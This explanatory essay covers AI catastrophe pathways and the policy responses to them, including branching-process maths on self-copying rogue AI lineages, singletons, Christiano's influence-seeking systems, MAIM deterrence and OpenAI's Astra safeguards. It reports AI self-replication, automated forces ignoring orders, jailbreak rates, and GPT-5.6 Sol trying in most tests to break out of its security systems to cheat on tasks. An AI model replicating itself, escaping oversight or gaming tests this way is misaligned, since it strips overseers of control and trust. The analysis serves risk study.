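METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents working inside these companies might have had a reason to set up a small "rogue deployment" and could plausibly have done so. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that operates on its own without anyone's knowledge. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed that, on test machines with deliberately weak security, a language model could copy itself and those copies could make further copies.

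Whether such a lineage would last can be modelled as a *branching process*, in which each member leaves a random number of successors. The mathematics goes back to 1873, when Francis Galton asked how likely a surname was to die out, given the chances of a man having no sons, one son and so on. Henry Watson's solution wrongly implied that every surname would eventually disappear.

Suppose each AI system leaves *m* surviving copies on average before somebody shuts it down. Suppose also that the number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual description of how many independent events happen in a fixed period. Let *s* be the chance that a lineage started by one system never dies out. The lineage ends only if the lineages of all the copies end. Averaging over the possible numbers of copies gives

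1 − s = e^(−ms).

When *m* is 1 or less, *s* must be zero, so the lineage is certain to die out, but it may persist when *m* is above 1.

| Average surviving copies per system | Chance that one release persists | Chance that at least one of twenty releases persists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.01 | 2% | 33% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 80% | over 99.9% |

At an average of 1.1 copies per system, most lineages die out early by chance. A third of the original systems leave no copies. But once twenty members are running, the chance that all their lineages die out is about 2%, the same as for twenty independent releases. A person who could keep releasing the system would need fewer than six attempts, on average, to start a lineage that persists.

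A single release at 1.1 will probably die out, but if competition gives twenty careless or malicious people the means to make one each, at least one lineage will almost certainly persist. This assumes the releases are independent. If all twenty systems spread through the same software flaw and one update fixes it, they may all die out.

The average number of copies per system doesn't by itself determine whether a release persists. Suppose one system in ten finds a badly defended network and installs eleven copies there, while the other nine install none. The average is still 1.1, but a single release now persists only about 2% of the time. If every system left at least one surviving copy, the population would never die out.

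Even if copying follows a Poisson distribution, 18% is an upper bound on the chance that an unchanging system survives. The model keeps *m* at 1.1 forever, but in practice the most vulnerable machines would run out and defenders would respond. If defenders stopped more than one copy in eleven, *m* would fall below 1 and the lineage would die out, however large it had become. If *m* were 2, they would have to stop more than half the copies. The bound fails if the copies vary, because a variant that spreads more easily can raise *m* again.

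A lineage can also survive without causing a catastrophe, because survival in this model only means that some copies are always running, even if they do nothing except use other people's electricity. A lineage that is certain to die out can still do harm first. If each system makes 0.9 copies on average, one release produces an average of ten systems in total, counting the original. At 0.99 copies, the average is a hundred. These averages combine many small lineages with a few very large ones, so a single release could produce thousands of systems before the last one stopped.

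If a lineage survives and its copies vary, the intentions of the person who released it matter less with each round of copying. That person might have released the system as a prank, or to mine cryptocurrency, but selection would then favour the copies best at finding machines and avoiding removal, and arresting the person wouldn't stop those copies.

### One actor can end the competition

A singleton would have the opposite effect on competition. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

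A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. He also included a self-enforcing moral code, whose followers favour each other and so give everyone else a reason to join. Companies and individuals could still compete inside a singleton, and only the competition between independent powers at the top would have to end.

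One actor could create a singleton by gaining a decisive lead in AI and using it to stop others from catching up. A singleton could also form by agreement. Bostrom noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and suggested that another catastrophe could increase support for a common authority. A lone attacker with no hope of ruling the world might therefore still end competition between states by causing such a catastrophe. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because societies have tended to organise on ever larger scales, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies.

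The main argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent powers might never solve. It could stop arms races and change which behaviour succeeds, so that selection no longer favoured systems that are bad for people. In the game-theory examples, the players have to reach a good equilibrium themselves, whereas a singleton could change the payoffs.

The main argument against a singleton is that a bad one would ruin everything at once. If one country adopts a disastrous economic system today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to places that do better. None of these corrections would be possible under a bad singleton. Surveillance and other security technology might also let it prevent any internal challenge, perhaps forever.

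Whether competition or a singleton is safer depends partly on how long the dangers of competition last. Suppose competition carries a 1% chance of permanent disaster each year, while a singleton would remove that risk but has a 30% chance of being permanently bad itself. Competition is safer for the first 35 years, because its cumulative chance of disaster stays below 30%. After that, the chance exceeds 30% and keeps rising towards certainty. But if people learn to manage the danger and the yearly risk halves every ten years, the chance that disaster ever happens is only about 18%, and competition is safer over any period. These figures are invented, but they show why people who agree about next year's risk can still disagree about singletons.

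How a singleton forms also affects how likely it is to be harmful. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams can win by skipping precautions, so a singleton created by the winner of such a race might be misaligned, or controlled by people who took large risks with everyone else's lives. An authority negotiated by many countries would at least have had to satisfy more than one of them.

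### Competition that nobody can negotiate away

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, distinguishes two complaints about competition that people often confuse. The first is that competition leads to results that are worse for everyone involved, as in an arms race. He is fairly optimistic about this problem, because every party would prefer to stop and better technology may help them make agreements they can trust. The second is that good values may have a built-in disadvantage, which an agreement wouldn't fix.

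Carlsmith began by distinguishing work from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard don't do the guarding, but the guard's work still serves their concern for their children. Carlsmith thinks people will be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers once AI is advanced enough, but human values might still survive if AI systems competed on people's behalf.

That hope relies on what alignment researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds roughly that agents with good values can copy whatever strategies work for others. For example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is human happiness both need resources first, so the second can do everything the first does until it is time to use those resources.

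Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The paperclip machine wouldn't do this, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips. It would sign a treaty against such waste, but the locust has no reason to, because it wants to consume resources this way. Good agents may also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie, have to protect fragile human bodies, or stop to think about whether a plan is right.

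Small handicaps matter more over Carlsmith's very long timescale. In an earlier example, spending a little on people halved a company's size relative to its rival in 152 years. After about 1,500 years, its relative size would be a thousandth of what it was at the start.

The usual remedy for locust-like values is to stop agents who hold them from arising or becoming powerful. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. The power to do this could lead to totalitarian rule, or to stagnation in which the authorities suppress anything new. He still concludes that the best futures would require constraining competition a good deal, at least where locust-like values are involved.

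He conceded that he had chosen the most awkward rival he could think of, and competition may never produce it. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80%, in which case a locust couldn't easily take resources that others already held. On that view, doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The 80% is weak evidence because it is a personal estimate about technology that doesn't exist, but the argument is right that the danger depends on whether defenders have the advantage.

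An audience member objected that markets reward companies for giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to demand in proportion to the money behind it. If unconscious machines have most of the money, a thriving market will mostly serve them. His reply returns to the concern of Kulveit and colleagues that people may lose their economic power.

Carlsmith's argument supports a limited authority better than it supports a singleton that governs everything. Another questioner said his conclusion sounded much like how liberal democracies already restrict capitalist competition in particular places. But a body that could enforce even one ban on every power in the world would come close to meeting Bostrom's definition of a singleton, so the choice is mostly about how much a singleton should control.

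### Gradual decline with a sudden end

Two well-known accounts of AI catastrophe include both slow change across society and sudden collapse. One is *What failure looks like*, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) presented as a more realistic alternative to the stereotype of one powerful, malicious system that surprises its makers.

In the first part of his story, AI makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging reports, and a system that learns by trial and error will use whichever works. Companies, investors and legislatures have similar trouble. People correct the measures until the whole arrangement becomes too complicated for them to understand. They may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

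The second part concerns systems that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, because high-scoring systems get used. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. He noted as one reason for hope that training changes systems gradually and might give them roughly the right aims before they are sophisticated enough to scheme.

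Influence-seeking systems would be helpful at first, since people can still replace the ones that misbehave. But as society automates more, it may reach a point where it couldn't recover from many automated systems failing together. Behaving well would then no longer benefit the systems. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could cause a few of them to fail, which would make the shock worse and cause others to fail. Like depositors in a bank run, the systems wouldn't have to conspire for this to happen.

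In Christiano's story, the risk from competition turns into the risk from harmful systems. Selection produces influence-seeking systems and economic pressure makes society depend on them, after which a single shock can be enough to cause a catastrophe. He also expected that if AI progress were very fast, this would happen inside one laboratory before AI had spread through the economy, and would look more like the stereotyped catastrophe he began by rejecting. The single dangerous system would still come from selection, in this case among the many behaviours that training tried.

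The shock isn't essential, however. Christiano described a bloodless ending in which military leaders give an order one day and the automated forces ignore it.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" hypothesis from an "accumulative" one. Under the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligent system causes abrupt, large-scale events. It can reach nearly everything, and each success makes it harder to stop. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions, each damaging particular parts of society. Because those parts depend on each other, the damage adds up and weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

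Her main example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has damaged public debate, household devices are full of security holes, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In a healthier society, the same attack might have caused severe but brief disruption.

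Kasirzadeh considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its prospects for good. She answered that the modern world is far more connected, and cited COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies worldwide. But most of those economies recovered, so the pandemic is weak evidence that the damage from such a shock would be permanent. She also left open where the critical thresholds lie and how the feedback loops would interact. Without estimates of both, it will be hard to tell a society close to collapse from one in a temporary decline.

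Kasirzadeh treats the two hypotheses as different causal pathways, but her accumulative pathway needs a trigger, which one attacker could supply. In her example, someone who saw only the last day would think the cyberattack was the work of a single actor. Whether one actor can cause a catastrophe alone therefore depends on the condition of everyone else.

Suppose the chance of an attack large enough to bring down a healthy society is 0.1% a year, and attacks a tenth as large are ten times as common. If accumulated damage leaves the society able to withstand only a tenth of what it once could, the yearly chance of collapse rises to 1%. The chance of collapse within fifty years rises from about 5% to about 40%, even though the attackers are no more numerous or capable. In the formula for rare actors, the society's lower resilience raises *q*.

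The benefit of stopping an attack also depends on how fragile the society is. If the society is healthy, police who catch the one group capable of destroying it may have removed most of the danger for decades. If it is fragile, many other groups, or a bad storm, could still cause the same catastrophe the following year.

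## What each view implies for policy

People who see competition as the main danger will want to change what companies and governments gain by racing. Those who fear a single attacker or system will want fewer people to have the means to do harm, and better protection against anyone who still has them. These policies partly overlap, but they conflict over how many people should have powerful AI.

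### Changing what competition rewards

Liability law makes a company pay for the harm its products cause, so skipping a safety test becomes less profitable. It works best when the harm is moderate. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and its system has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected payment is at most $1 billion a year. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because insurers would have a reason to inspect the company, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion either.

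Audits can catch a problem before it does harm. If skipping a test is worth $40 million to a company and auditors catch one such case in four, the fine has to be over $160 million to make skipping unprofitable. Auditors also have to report what they find, and whether they do depends partly on who pays them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

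Rivals could also agree to slow down together. Such an agreement changes the competition only if each side can check that the other is keeping it. Otherwise, a company or country that complies may fall behind one that cheats.

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend "absolute and complete" centralised human control over which AI systems reproduce, because anything less would favour the systems best at escaping control. Nobody has ever had absolute control over files that people can copy. Centralised control would also create a new danger by giving one actor the power to decide which AI systems the whole world could use. The ban Boudry endorsed, on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, is less ambitious than absolute control and more practical.

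### Limiting what one actor can do

In the formula for rare actors, restricting access reduces the number of people who could attempt a catastrophe, screening users makes those who have access less likely to try, and better defences make an attempt less likely to succeed. OpenAI used all three when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it built an attack that escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer.

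OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. It also made the model refuse more kinds of requests from accounts it considered risky. The general version reached far more people. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that selected organisations would get it first, and paying customers and developers within days.

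In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who made eight attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore adds separate software that looks for abuse, including across several conversations, and it can act against the accounts of users who keep trying.

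These controls are useless against someone who steals the model. Wildeford and Delaney judged in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Better security for a model's weights (its parameters) would reduce that risk, but some employees need access to the weights to do their work. If 50 employees can each copy the weights alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding to do so in a given year, the yearly risk of theft is about 5%. If copying requires two people, the chance that at least two are willing that year is about 0.1%, and they would still have to find each other. A two-person rule won't stop a company head who can change it, so insiders at the top need outside supervision.

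Strengthening defences first means giving defenders a new capability before attackers have it. During testing, Astra discovered and exploited two unknown flaws, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, defenders have about that long to find and fix such flaws. But the restrictions also slow defenders outside the chosen group. OpenAI expected its safeguards to block some legitimate security work at launch.

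### Should more people have powerful AI?

Spreading a capability adds checks on any one power, but it also increases the number of people who could do harm. Concentrating the capability reduces both.

Suppose each holder of a powerful system has a 0.01% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. A sole holder also has a 2% chance per year of using it to seize power, and this second danger shrinks in proportion to the number of holders, because they can resist each other. With *n* holders, the yearly risk is roughly

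0.01% × n + 2% / n.

In an invented example, the risk is about 2% with one holder of a capability, 0.3% with 14, which is about the safest number, and 10% with a thousand. If better defences make each holder a hundred times less likely to cause a catastrophe, the safest number rises to about 141, and the risk with a thousand holders falls to 0.1%. The example shows why there isn't one correct degree of openness. A capability that would be reckless to spread today may be safe to spread once the defences are in place.

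The calculation treats all holders as equals, which they usually aren't. A student with a downloaded model might be able to hurt many people but can't do much to restrain a company with a million chips. Giving the model to another student therefore increases the risk of such an attack and does little to restrain the company. A rival company or a foreign government with its own data centres is a more effective check.

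People can also supervise a powerful system without having a copy of it. An auditor, court or parliamentary committee can restrain a developer if it has access to the developer's records and the authority to act on them. This spreads control without spreading the capability, but it fails if the developer can ignore or capture its supervisors.

### The open-weight dispute

Mark Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that publishing model weights keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. If everybody has models of a similar generation, he wrote, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors who have less. Meta was publishing its leading models at the time and had a commercial interest in others building on them.

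Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. For example, an open model adds very little when it explains something available in any textbook.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers how states should handle AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It warns that widely available AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, and it argues that models with the skills of an expert virologist should never be released with open weights. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, and users can remove the safeguards.

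Zuckerberg's argument about computing power is stronger for some threats than for others. A large institution can use its computing power to search its own software for flaws, which gives it an advantage over a lone hacker. But more computing power won't let it vaccinate a population in a week, so having the same model as the attacker is much less reassuring when the threat is a pathogen.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The best-known break-ins by AI agents involved closed-weight models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so keeping weights closed doesn't prevent accidents. This doesn't show that open-weight models are safer, because closed models are usually more capable and the developers were testing these ones in unusual conditions. The laboratory trial with novices is evidence against a large marginal risk from the models of mid-2025, but today's open-weight models are probably more capable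 than the closed ones in the trial.

Another benefit of openness is that rivals can judge each other's progress more easily. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that China's open models let American analysts see how advanced those models are, but also carry proliferation risks. Less secrecy could calm a race in which each side fears that the other is about to win. It could also intensify the race if a published model shows that the two sides are close, as happens in the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues.

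The case for restricting every open-weight model is weak, since most of them add little to what closed models already offer. There is a much stronger case for restricting a few abilities that could let one person kill very large numbers of people. Delaying a release until defenders have time to prepare would give up less than a permanent ban. Restricting abilities and delaying releases both depend on testing models before release.

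### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, combines the two views. It proposes an equilibrium based on threats to deal with rival states, and limits on access to deal with terrorists and other rogue actors.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the equilibrium "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could begin by secretly degrading the training of its models and eventually attack its data centres. If every state expects this, none should try to win outright. Rivals have a reason to strike whether they expect the project to succeed or fail, because success might let one state dominate them and failure might release a superintelligence that nobody controls.

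Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM relies on striking first. Its name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear arrangement in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the clearest trigger for a strike would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and build their own successors.

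MAIM therefore works only if a lead in AI could give one state decisive power, since its rivals would otherwise have little reason to risk a war. Those rivals must also detect the leading state's project in time, be able to disable it, and convince its owners that they are willing to do so. Today's leading projects use enormous data centres that are hard to hide, which helps with both detection and sabotage.

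Threats like these don't work against a terrorist group that has no data centre and doesn't care if it survives. The rest of the strategy therefore keeps dangerous AI away from such groups. Governments would track advanced chips to prevent smuggling, and developers would protect model weights, guard against insiders and screen their users. Deterrence also depends on these limits, because a state can threaten a few large projects but couldn't sabotage thousands of small ones if anyone could run a superintelligence at home.

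The two halves can also conflict, because the security that keeps model weights away from terrorists would also make them harder for a rival state to steal. Wildeford and Delaney note that China could keep up with the United States by stealing its models, which would prevent either country from gaining a large lead. A commenter defending MAIM under their article even calls theft arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between states.

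### Objections to mutual sabotage

Three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, criticised the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). In the later *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He adds that AI development has no obvious point at which to attack, and that a state that reached superintelligence first could block the attack. The result might be two countries watching each other with near-paranoia, ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence.

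According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND researchers also objected that being sabotaged costs a state about as much as halting voluntarily, since it loses its AI project either way. A little algebra shows why this matters. Let *V* be the value of winning, *d* the chance that rivals stop the project and *C* any further cost of being stopped. If halting is worth 0, racing is worth

(1 − d) × V − d × C.

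When *C* is 0, racing is better as long as there is any chance of winning. If *V* is 10 and *C* is 1, rivals have to stop the project more than 91% of the time to deter it. If *C* is also 10, the threshold falls to 50%. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be useful even if they don't halt the race, because a state would have to spend money to protect its project and might choose less dangerous methods. Such costs would make racing less attractive, but nobody knows whether they would be large enough to deter it.

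Arnold's main concern is that states can't see what their rivals are doing. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm doesn't show up in satellite photographs. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it surprised senior American officials, partly because it had needed much less infrastructure than they expected. False alarms are dangerous too. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and spies detect this 90% of the time. If they also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years when the rival isn't close, nearly three-quarters of all their alarms are false.

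Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. States will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to sabotage them whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, so it is better to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack. They recommend moving from espionage to verification, for example by checking where chips are and having AI systems help inspect data centres. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. The United States hasn't specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet rivals still seem reluctant to risk one.

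The reply about the race is convincing, but the comparison with cyberattacks is less so. Everyone can see when a power grid has been attacked, but AI research becomes automated gradually, and a company could go from automating half of it to automating nearly all of it without any event as visible as an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond if they could recognise it.

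Wildeford and Delaney doubt that deterrence will work but support many of the measures against proliferation. Supporting these measures requires less agreement about the future, since a theft or terrorist attack would be harmful whether or not superintelligence led to world domination.

Mazarr's alternative starts with a promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other's progress, avoid falling far behind and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over winning the race or slowing it. Both proposals assume that a country can survive being somewhat behind. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance gives anyone total control. If he is wrong,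 a resilient country could still lose everything to a rival that pulled far ahead.

MAIM recommends keeping data centres open to attack and putting them in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, while Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and harden them. Hardening reduces the temptation to strike first, but it could make it more difficult for anyone to shut down a misaligned system running inside.

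### What companies and governments have done

Astra's restricted features address the risk from single actors. OpenAI chose the restrictions and can relax them, and they don't stop a competitor from releasing a similar model without them. Illinois addressed competition by requiring audits by law, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. A legal duty applies to every company it covers, regardless of what rivals do, so a careful company has less to lose by complying.

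The voluntary White House accord of 29 September combines both approaches. Its six signatories are competitors who promised to adopt similar precautions, but most of these are meant to stop individual models from doing harm. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of oversight. Companies would monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for unintended hacking. An internal team would check the monitoring, outside auditors would check both, and an independent committee of the board would review the audits and make sure the company fixed any problems. None of these layers restricts the publication of model weights.

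CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the White House and the companies set deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the first board committee reviews by the end of January. The deadlines make broken promises easier to notice, but they don't come with penalties. Each company also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

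Existing law may have more force. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and that a government task force is considering how to apply current liability law to them. The task force should publish its wider report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027, if it keeps to the 120 days mentioned in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, a vice-chair of the task force, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. That worry is reasonable for any licensing system that only the largest companies can afford, since such a system would concentrate power while preventing misuse.

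### Measures that help under both views

Outside supervision of leading developers is useful whichever danger is greater. An auditor who can examine training records might discover that a company is cutting corners to keep up with a rival, or that someone is secretly training a model to be loyal to them personally. But the auditor needs real access and shouldn't depend on the company for future contracts.

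Monitoring AI agents at work also protects against more than one danger. OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards for both malicious users and a model that acts against its instructions. To test for the second danger, it set very hard hacking tasks that a model could cheat on by breaking into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself and later shelved Astra's successor over its behaviour, so Astra's result is not a reason to stop monitoring later models.

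Resilience may be the easiest measure for competitors to accept, because it can benefit the country or company that pays for it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that AI competition is also a marathon, in which the result is the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose two countries start equally rich. One grows by 5% a year but loses a fifth of its output to an AI-caused disaster after ten years. The other spends more on protection and grows by 4% a year, but loses only a twentieth of its output in the same disaster. The second country ends up about 8% richer than the first.

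According to RAND's summary of Jackson's findings, even modest advantages in resilience could let countries or companies that lose the race to advanced AI pull ahead later. The claim comes from scenarios, and a government that has never suffered the kind of disaster resilience protects against may still prefer extra growth. But backup power, secure software and early detection of epidemics would reduce the damage from a lone attacker, a misaligned system or a gradual build-up of failures, and a country can start on them without its rivals' agreement.
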